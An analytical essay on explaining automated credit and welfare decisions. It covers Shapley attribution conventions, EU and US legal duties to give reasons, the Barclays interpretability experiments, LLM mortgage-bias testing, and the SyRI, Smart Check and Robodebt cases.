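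Suppose knowing only an applicant's late payments lowers the expected score by 40 points, knowing only the applicant's debts lowers it by 20, and knowing both lowers it by 90. If late payments are counted first, they account for 40 points and debts for the remaining 50. If debts are counted first, they account for 20 and late payments for 70. Averaging over the two orders gives 55 points for late payments and 35 for debts, which add up to 90.

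For n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With 30 inputs, there are more than 500 million possible sets of the other inputs for each input, so most versions of SHAP estimate the values from a sample. For tree models, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly without going through every set.

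### When the main reason depends on a convention

The formula leaves v(S) undefined because a credit model cannot run with some of its inputs missing. The analyst has to fill in the missing values, and two conventions are common. The marginal convention takes values from other applicants regardless of the known inputs, while the conditional convention uses only values that fit the known inputs.

In a simple example, a model computes f = 2x₁, where x₁ is the applicant's repayment record at one credit agency. The data also contains x₂, the record at a second agency, which always equals x₁. Both have a mean of 0, and this applicant has −1 on both, so the score is −2, compared with an average score of 0.

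If only x₂ is known, the marginal convention fills in x₁ from other applicants, whose average is 0, so the expected score stays at 0. The model never uses x₂, so x₂ gets no share. Under the conditional convention, x₂ = −1 implies x₁ = −1, so the expected score falls to −2 once either record is known. Each record gets −2 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so its average share is −1.

Adding a third input, time in the current job, shows how this affects a refusal letter. This input is unrelated to the other two. The model is now f = 2x₁ + 1.5x₃, and the applicant has −1 on all three inputs.

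| Input | Marginal convention | Conditional convention |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment record, first agency (x₁) | −2 | −1 |
| Repayment record, second agency (x₂) | 0 | −1 |
| Time in current job (x₃) | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | −3.5 | −3.5 |

Two correct calculations for the same model, applicant and score give different main reasons for the refusal. The main reason is the repayment record under the marginal convention and the time in the current job under the conditional convention.

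For a refusal letter, the marginal convention seems the better choice. In the passage that Compliance Alliance reproduces, the CFPB asks for an accurate description of the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and this model doesn't score x₂. But the marginal convention evaluates the model on applicants who cannot exist, with a good record at one agency and a bad one at the other. A complicated model may behave strangely on such combinations because its training data contained none.

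It can also give different reasons for models that behave identically in use. A model that computes x₁ + x₂ + 1.5x₃ gives every real applicant the same score as the one above, but its marginal values are −1, −1 and −1.5, so the main reason is now time in the job. Chance during training may determine which of the two models a bank ends up with.

Here the bank can easily fix the problem by adding up the two repayment records before ranking the reasons, since they total −2 under either convention and for either model. Real inputs are harder to group because they usually overlap only partly. There is no formula for deciding whether income and postcode, for example, are one reason or two, so someone has to make that judgment.

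Even before machine learning, lenders using the same easily understood model could give different main reasons for denying credit, depending on which accepted method they followed. For traditional scorecards, the CFPB's commentary allows a lender to choose the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant has 20 points for repayments and 30 for debts. If all applicants average 50 and 45, the larger shortfall is in repayments. If those who just passed average 35 and 55, it is in debts.

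Applicants have the most to lose when a bank doesn't disclose the method it uses to explain credit decisions. The bank can reduce that risk by choosing and documenting its method before it sees any results, then checking how often another reasonable method would have changed the main reason given in a letter. The choice hardly matters if the reason would change in one letter in fifty, but if it would change in one in three, the bank has a good argument for using a simpler model.

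### Whether reading internals would give better reasons

TreeSHAP already uses the internals of tree models, since it works from their splits. The disagreement between conventions remains because it is about what to compare the applicant with, which the trees do not determine. Models built to be interpretable avoid some of the difficulty, since a bank can at least see that x₂ has no curve or no points.

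Language models do have activations, so a bank that used one to assess loan applications could patch them, replacing the part that encodes the repayment record to see whether the answer changes. But the bank would have to choose whether to replace it with zero, an average, or the value from another applicant's file. Yavuz's experiments on capital cities showed how much that choice can matter, so patching has its own version of the problem of conventions.

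The result would also have to make sense in a letter to a refused applicant. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, searched a public collection of sparse autoencoder features for "credit risk related". One label they found was "issues related to financial risk and assessment". That label would not help a refused applicant, and it is the sort of broad reason the CFPB's 2023 circular warned against. Tatsat and Shater acknowledge that finding an important neuron or attention head doesn't always reveal how much something like a credit score influenced the decision. They recommend combining such tools with methods that don't need access to the model's internals.

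### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the person's own result.

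The EU Court of Justice settled much of that dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria to refuse a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria then resisted explaining how it had reached the result.

The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to CK's personal data to reach that result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient.

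The explanation therefore has to be both faithful to how the model made the decision and useful to the person receiving it. A perfect circuit diagram of a language model would be faithful but too detailed to be useful to that person. A plausible account that the model generates of its own reasoning might be useful to them without being faithful.

The Court also indicated that it could be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The model f = 2x₁ + 1.5x₃ shows how this differs from a Shapley value. Suppose the applicant scored −3.5 and needed −1.8. With an average repayment record, the applicant would have scored −1.5 and passed. With an average time in the job, the score would have been −2, still a refusal. The lender can work this out by rerunning the model with different inputs, without dividing the score among the inputs or looking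 at any activations.

When a lender explains a decision by naming a change that would have reversed it, several changes might be enough, and the lender has to choose which to mention. It should avoid changes the applicant cannot make, such as being ten years older. But the claim that a particular change would have reversed the decision is either true or false of the model, regardless of which attribution convention the lender prefers.

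Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The Court held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision had excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that national law cannot do this.

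CK's argument therefore gets an independent hearing, though CK may still not see everything. The procedure works well for a scorecard, because a judge can read a table of points. If the secret is a neural network, the judge would receive millions or billions of weights and would need an expert to learn anything from them. A tool that reads the network's internals might then serve as legal evidence about whether the company's simple explanation is true.

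The right under Article 15(1)(h) applies mainly to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover a case that a loan officer really weighs. But a scoring company is not exempt just because someone else sends the refusal. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 (C-634/21), the Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

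### What a validator needs

Validators ask whether the model will keep working and for whom it might fail. In April 2026, US regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* divides validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether changes in customers or markets have made the model less reliable.

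Explanations of how a model works have an obvious place only in the assessment of conceptual soundness. The guidance suggests that for some models, "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind the design, but it does not specify any measures. SHAP is better suited to this task than to refusal letters, because a validator can look across thousands of applicants for an input that pushes scores in a direction bankers would not expect. The choice of convention can change the main reason given for one applicant, but this matters less when the validator is looking for a pattern and can try both conventions.

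The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, the main subject of interpretability research, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI models and mentions interpretability measures for them, but in credit these models are mostly tree ensembles, which have no activations to measure. The guidance and interpretability research overlap mainly on non-generative neural networks, such as those some banks use to detect fraud.

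The guidance also does not create duties. It is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, lists what the new guidance replaced, including the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The bulletin also announced a forthcoming public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

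The OCC partly filled the gap for language models in November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their expected progress. The framework covers credit decisions among other uses and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that banks base the strength of their controls on the harm a failure could cause rather than on how sophisticated the technology is.

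Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists explainability among the factors a bank could consider when it classifies how risky a use of AI is. The framework sets no new requirements. Opacity may make it harder for a bank to explain an outcome or notice a breach, but it doesn't change the bank's legal obligations. A US lender that used a language model to refuse loans would still have to give applicants specific reasons under Regulation B, and it would have little official guidance on how to find them.

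Canada has taken a broader approach. Its banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, which takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline explicitly covers AI and machine learning, and calls for institutions to match their controls to the risk of each model. A Canadian bank therefore has one framework for its scorecards and its language models, whereas a large US bank has to work with two documents.

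*Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, examines the difficulty of requiring explanations of complex models. They observe that rules on model risk often imply that banks can explain their models, even where the rules do not mention explainability. Yet explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME can be inaccurate and unstable. They suggest that supervisors could accept less explainable models that perform better, provided banks manage the risks with other safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict where banks use them or set a minimum for the results.

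That is a reasonable compromise for the validator, who can rely on tests of outcomes and limits on the model's use. It helps applicants less, because better average accuracy doesn't explain why the bank refused them, and extra capital protects the bank's depositors rather than the people it refuses.

### The experiments at Barclays

Tatsat and Shater's paper is the most detailed attempt so far by people at a bank to use a language model's internals for financial tasks. As far as they knew in 2025, it was the first such study in finance. They used small public models, GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, and worked mostly with sparse autoencoders that others had trained.

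The largest experiment classified news about companies. People had sorted sentences into five categories, from very negative to very positive, according to what the news meant for a company's financial health or its ability to repay debt. Gemma-2B then did the same, first normally and then with a "credit risk" feature strengthened. This steering raised the number of "very positive" sentences the model classified correctly from 654 to 953, and reduced the number it misclassified as "somewhat positive" from 769 to 473. The number of neutral sentences it mistook for somewhat positive fell from 132 to 36.

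These are large improvements, but Tatsat and Shater compared the steered model only with the unsteered one. The prompt asked for the "sentiment" of each sentence without mentioning debt or financial health, the criteria the human labellers had used. Adding those criteria to the prompt might have produced the same gain. Tatsat and Shater suggest that steering could make such instructions unnecessary, and give the example of asking the model to analyse text from a credit risk perspective. On AxBench, however, prompting beat this kind of steering by a wide margin. It would also have been useful to test the effect of strengthening a random feature, since steering may have made the model more likely to choose extreme categories regardless of what the feature meant.

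The experiment closest to lending was on bias. Tatsat and Shater wrote a few sentences with biased statements about loan applicants and looked for features that responded strongly to them. They then calculated what share of the active features in a new text were on this list, and flagged the text if the share was too high. The paper shows the results for five sentences:

| Text about the application | Share of bias-related features | Flagged? |
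|---|---|---|
| Single mother, irregular income, so high risk | 41% | Yes |
| Men repay more responsibly than women | 40% | Yes |
| Refused because female entrepreneurs often default | 36% | Yes |
| Stable job and good credit score | 28% | No |
| Assessed on income and debts | 25% | No |

A search for the words "mother", "male" and "female" would have flagged the same three texts. The features also seem unspecific, because they make up a quarter of those active on a sentence only about income and debts. More importantly, the test detects biased language in a document, so it would miss a model that refuses women more often but writes neutral letters. To find that bias, the analysts would have had to change the features and check whether the model's decisions changed.

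Another experiment used features to decide when a model should look something up. If two finance-related features made up less than 20% of the total activation, the system searched a database of official filings before answering. Tatsat and Shater demonstrate this on one question, about the deadline for a form that US companies file with the securities regulator. The search made the answer more detailed and added a source, but the model already gave the usual deadline of four business days without it. The features are also a doubtful guide to errors, because they indicate that the model is dealing with finance, and it can be wrong about finance while they are fully active.

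The work on GPT-2 used patching to look for the layers and attention heads that help the model complete sentences, such as one about a company with growing revenue. The results pointed to heads in layers 8 and 10. In the paper's example, however, the clean and corrupted sentences differ only in the last word, "increase" or "decrease", which is the word the model is supposed to predict. Changing "grows" to "shrinks" would have been a better test of whether those heads carry information about revenue.

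None of this is a tool in production. Tatsat and Shater call the methods potential applications that are "not yet widely known or implemented" in real financial systems, and their paper does not claim to represent the bank's views. The trade publication Risk.net published a version of the paper in September 2026 (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). A month later, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) introduced a podcast about the two researchers' "method for monitoring AI". That phrase describes the method's purpose and is not evidence that Barclays relies on it.

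### Testing a lending model from the outside

A simpler way for a validator to check for bias is to change the application and see whether the answer changes. Bowen, Price and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024). They varied the applicant's stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications and asked language models from three leading companies for a recommendation. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants. Instructing the models to make unbiased decisions removed the approval gap and reduced the interest rate gap.

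A bank can run this test on a supplier's model, so a tool based on activations would have to find something the test misses.

Real applications may not state the applicant's race, but a model may infer it from an address or a name. Changing a stated race does not test for this inference, and changing an address also changes legitimate information, such as the value of the property. A validator with access to the model's activations could train a probe for race, patch only what the probe detects, and see whether the recommendation changes.

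Evidence from such an experiment may matter more in the US after the July 2026 change to Regulation B. According to NCLC, the new rule states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group. Treating applicants differently because of their race remains illegal. A gap in outcomes may therefore carry less weight under the Act than evidence that the model used race to reach its decision. Patching is designed to test whether the model did so.

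## Giving reasons for the decisions of public authorities

A public authority needs a legal basis for what it does to a citizen, and when it refuses a benefit it must usually give reasons. In administrative law, a reason connects a rule with facts. For example, an authority might explain in a refusal letter that the law limits a benefit to people with savings below €7,000, and that the claimant's bank statement shows €9,000. The claimant can answer by showing that €3,000 of this belongs to a relative. A court can set the refusal aside if the authority got the rule or the facts wrong.

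The cause of a model's decision need not be a reason that justifies it. Suppose a city uses a model to choose which benefit claims to investigate, and the model flags every claim that scores above 0.5. The model adds up the contributions of its inputs, so the city can tell a woman exactly why her claim scored 0.6. Her three changes of address in two years added 0.2, and without them her claim would have scored 0.4 and not been flagged. This explanation is faithful to the model, but it doesn't justify investigating her. No rule makes moving house a ground for suspicion, and her moves are not evidence that she misstated her income. The model counts them because past investigations found more mistakes in the claims of people who had moved.

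To justify using the model in general, the city could cite a law that lets it select claims by risk, and tests showing that changes of address predict mistakes. But its only reason to think she made a mistake would still be that she resembles people who did. If the investigation then finds undeclared savings, the city can give those as its reason for refusing the claim, without relying on the score.

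In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) makes a similar distinction for credit scoring, between how someone reaches a conclusion and the arguments that support it. People expect a judge to give the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, not to disclose which neurons fired. Górski thinks technical explanations often give people the equivalent of a list of neurons, and calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which an organisation formally complies with transparency rules without helping anyone.

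The comparison with judges also shows why causes still matter. A judge who was secretly influenced by a claimant's nationality could write a flawless judgment. An authority could use nationality to choose which claims to check, find real mistakes in some of them, and give each of those claimants a valid reason for refusal. The refusal letters would not reveal the discrimination. The claimant needs a reason, but a court or auditor examining how the authority selected people also needs to know the cause.

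### SyRI, a model the court could not check

The Dutch government used SyRI to link files from different agencies and look for possible fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax and housing. If the analysis indicated a higher risk, the responsible minister could issue a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating. The minister could keep the report for up to two years, and no law required anyone to tell the person about it.

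Civil society groups sued the State over SyRI. The Hague District Court's judgment, *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* (2020), records that the State described SyRI as comparing existing data with a simple decision tree. The risk model gave points for each indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and produced a potential hit if the total reached a threshold. If that was accurate, SyRI was close to a scorecard, one of the easiest kinds of model to explain.

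The State would not disclose SyRI's indicators or risk model because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. The court therefore could not verify even the simple decision tree, and found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report. It also could not tell whether the safeguards against bias were sufficient. This gap was serious because the government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the system might have linked risk to poverty or an immigrant background.

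In February 2020, the court held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to respect for private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. It accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and did not reject risk profiles in principle. It left open whether other safeguards could make up for a lack of insight into the model.

The court accepted, as a factual assumption, that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, although the judgment is sometimes taken as a ruling against opaque AI. A better interpretability tool would not have helped the court, because the State withheld the model itself. The court also quoted a warning about more complex systems from the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation. The Council wrote that an authority relying even partly on a self-learning system cannot properly justify its decisions if officials do not understand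 why the system has found a link.

### Smart Check, an open model that still failed

Amsterdam's Smart Check was much more open. The city wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding more applications it should reject. It chose an explainable boosting machine, in which anyone with the model can see how each input affects the score. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, based on the city's documents and code and on results the city calculated for the journalists.

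The model used 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background, and sent applications that scored above 0.56 for investigation. The city first tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, in a trial that had no consequences for the applicants. The original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much the verdict on bias depends on the measure:

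| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third measure because needless investigations can be distressing and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly.

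It could not have equalised all three figures, because the third is the first multiplied by the second. If a third of the flags on non-Dutch applicants had remained wrong, the city would have had to flag 41% of them to bring the share wrongly flagged down to 13.7%, which is still more than the 34.6% of Dutch applicants it flagged.

To reduce the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among applicants who had not needed investigating. Before this change, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and afterwards the two groups were nearly equal. But on the fourth measure, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants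 grew.

The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. In late November 2023, the city announced it was shelving the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, while caseworkers had previously flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. A low threshold could explain the extra investigations but not why the bias changed direction.

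Amsterdam discovered the bias by counting outcomes for each group, a test that would have worked just as well on a black box. The readable model could not have shown a contribution for nationality because nationality was not an input. Any effect had to come through inputs that correlate with it. Interpretability may have made it easier for the city to open its work to outsiders, but the city still had to test the model for bias.

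### Robodebt, a simple rule without a legal basis

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, failed even though its central calculation was easy to understand. The scheme divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The student's annual income was A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The student correctly reported no income while on benefits, but based on this average would appear to have A$500 of undeclared income in each of those fortnights, and the scheme could demand repayment.

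Entitlement depended on what people had earned in each fortnight, which an annual average could not establish. In *Amato v Commonwealth*, a 2019 Federal Court case, the government conceded that a debt calculated in this way had no proper legal basis. The government could always have explained the calculation completely and faithfully, since the method was simply to divide annual income by 26, but it had no reason to think that the result was a debt.

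### What Article 86 adds

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the deployer, here the authority using the system, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The system must be listed as a high-risk use in Annex III, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

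The main gain for citizens is that the right to an explanation under Article 86 covers decisions that officials take on the basis of a system's output. The data protection right at issue in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* applies mainly to decisions without meaningful human involvement. How far Article 86 extends is uncertain, because Recital 171, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* reproduces, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. An authority might argue that the right does not apply because its caseworker used the score as only one consideration among several.

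It is also unclear whether being flagged counts as a decision. The woman whose claim scored 0.6 has not lost her benefit, but investigators may now ask for her bank statements or visit her home. The SyRI judgment gives her some support, because the court found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it did not always lead to an investigation. But the court was answering a different legal question, so its finding does not settle how courts will read Article 86.

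Even if the right applies, the city might answer that the model selected her claim and a caseworker then reviewed it, which describes the system's role without explaining the score. She could reply that the "main elements" of a decision to investigate must include whatever raised the score, but the article does not make this explicit. The article also does not apply where EU law already provides the same right or where other laws make exceptions.

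A court may have to decide whether citizens can rely on Article 86 before the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. Those rules are in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which have been postponed to December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right itself is not postponed.

### Whether an explanation helps to contest a decision

A person may receive a faithful explanation and still be unable to show that the decision was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves a version of this for three common methods. It defines a decision as correct if the facts about the person warrant it, given how much risk of error the authority has chosen to accept.

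One method, the counterfactual explanation, describes a small change that would have reversed the result. Suppose the woman learns that the model would not have flagged her claim if she had moved twice instead of three times, and she objects that two such similar claims deserve the same treatment. Even if she is right, this shows only that the model is wrong about one of them, and the mistake may be passing the other claim rather than flagging hers.

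LIME has a similar weakness. If it indicates that an input pushes the score in a direction that makes no sense, and it describes the model accurately enough near her case, then the model's estimates must be wrong somewhere in that area, though not necessarily in her case. The third method, Anchors, finds conditions under which the model's answer rarely changes, and it also reveals only a nearby error. Most models make such errors, so finding one is a weak argument for reversing a particular decision.

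Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that would be stronger:

- **Disagreement between equally good models.** Suppose the city trains 100 models that differ only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, and 70 of them flag the claim. If flagging is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if it is incorrect, 70 are. The chance that the city's model is wrong is therefore at least 30%, assuming that its data are accurate and that the city has no good reason to prefer the model it used.
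- **Wrong data.** The woman proves that one of the three moves was a clerical error, and the model no longer flags her when the city corrects it.
- **Facts the model did not consider.** She shows that she moved between shelters after leaving a violent partner, which makes the moves a poor sign of a mistake in her claim.

None of this evidence requires an account of the model's internals. Freiesleben and colleagues say that EU data protection law arguably already entitles people to this evidence, but they rely on the right to contest a decision, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. They concede that training many models and answering every claimant could be expensive.

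They judge an authority by its own aims, so they deliberately leave out complaints that it used a forbidden ground. Counterfactuals are more helpful for such complaints. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant who learns that a white applicant with the same details would have been offered an interview. That can be enough to demand a review, whether or not race was the main reason for the rejection.

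Huang and Grote also set a lower standard. They ask whether information shows a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it is enough to overturn the decision. This partly explains why their conclusions differ. A citizen who has no access to the model may gain a great deal from a review.

Counterfactuals have limits even for discrimination. A model might treat women and immigrants fairly but discriminate against immigrant women, so one has to test combinations as well as single characteristics. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven possible changes to test, and ten give 1,023. An authority that chooses which results to disclose can leave out the embarrassing ones. In Smart Check, changing an applicant's nationality could not have changed the score, because nationality was not an input. Only a comparison between groups revealed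 the bias, and an individual applicant could not have made that comparison.

Both papers propose letting people query the model a limited number of times with inputs of their own choice. This would stop the authority from selecting the examples. Claimants could pool their answers, which might again raise the Dutch State's worry that people would adapt their behaviour. But a limited number of queries would reveal less than publishing the model.

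Other researchers have tried to match explanation methods to the law. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by properties such as faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The ranking could help an authority choose a method, but a highly ranked one may still not show the woman whether the city was right to flag her.

### Obstacles inside government

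An authority that buys a model may be unable to explain it because the supplier treats it as a trade secret. Górski discusses the US case of *Loomis*, in which the court accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending, partly because the sentence had a separate rationale. *Enabling contestation*, a dissertation on AI in the courts, warns that developers' business interests can block explanations and recommends addressing this during development. The best time for a city to demand access to the model and its test results is probably before it signs the contract. Governments also keep information about their systems secret, as in the SyRI case.

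Public registers of algorithms are supposed to let citizens find out which systems an authority uses. The Dutch government register's entry for Smart Check describes the system's purpose, its 15 data points, its training on historical data and the city's analysis of bias. There seems to be no reliable figure for how complete such registers are, and producing one would require an independent count of the systems in use. An entry also contains much less information than an auditor needs. Lighthouse Reports spent two years trying to get the training data, model file and code for a welfare risk model in Rotterdam.

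Authorities also need staff who can test a model and explain the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias. Even Amsterdam, which did far more, could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis. Explaining results is a separate skill from testing. The researcher Tessa Cramwinckel concludes in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*, an article from the Dutch statistics office CBS, that explainability usually means scientists can explain an algorithm to one another, but not to ordinary citizens.

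Caseworkers may also defer to the score. Górski cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which opaque risk assessments contributed to discrimination against families and officials relied on the results because a computer had produced them. An authority can measure this deference by giving some caseworkers the same claims without the scores. If caseworkers who see the scores investigate 90% of flagged claims and those who don't investigate only 50%, the scores are causing many of the decisions that the authority attributes to human judgment.

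### Whether authorities use tools that read internals

No public authority seems to have used a tool that reads a model's activations to explain or check a decision about a citizen. The systems in the three cases above had no activations to read, at least if SyRI was the decision tree the State described.

This may change if authorities let language models assess claims or draft decisions. A language model can easily write a letter that cites a rule and applies it to the facts. If an official checks the facts and agrees with the argument, the letter may be a good justification, even if it does not describe what led the model to recommend refusing the claim. An auditor who wanted to know whether nationality affected the recommendation could use the same tests as a bank's validator checking for race. The auditor would first change the nationality in the file and then, if the model might infer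 it from other details, patch the model's activations.

Freiesleben and colleagues expect that mechanistic interpretability, like the methods they studied, will not be enough by itself to overturn decisions. They have not proved this, but it is plausible for decisions that are simply mistaken, because no patch can show how much a claimant has in savings. It is less convincing for discrimination, which they set aside, because a patch that changes the recommendation is evidence about the claimant's own case rather than a similar one.
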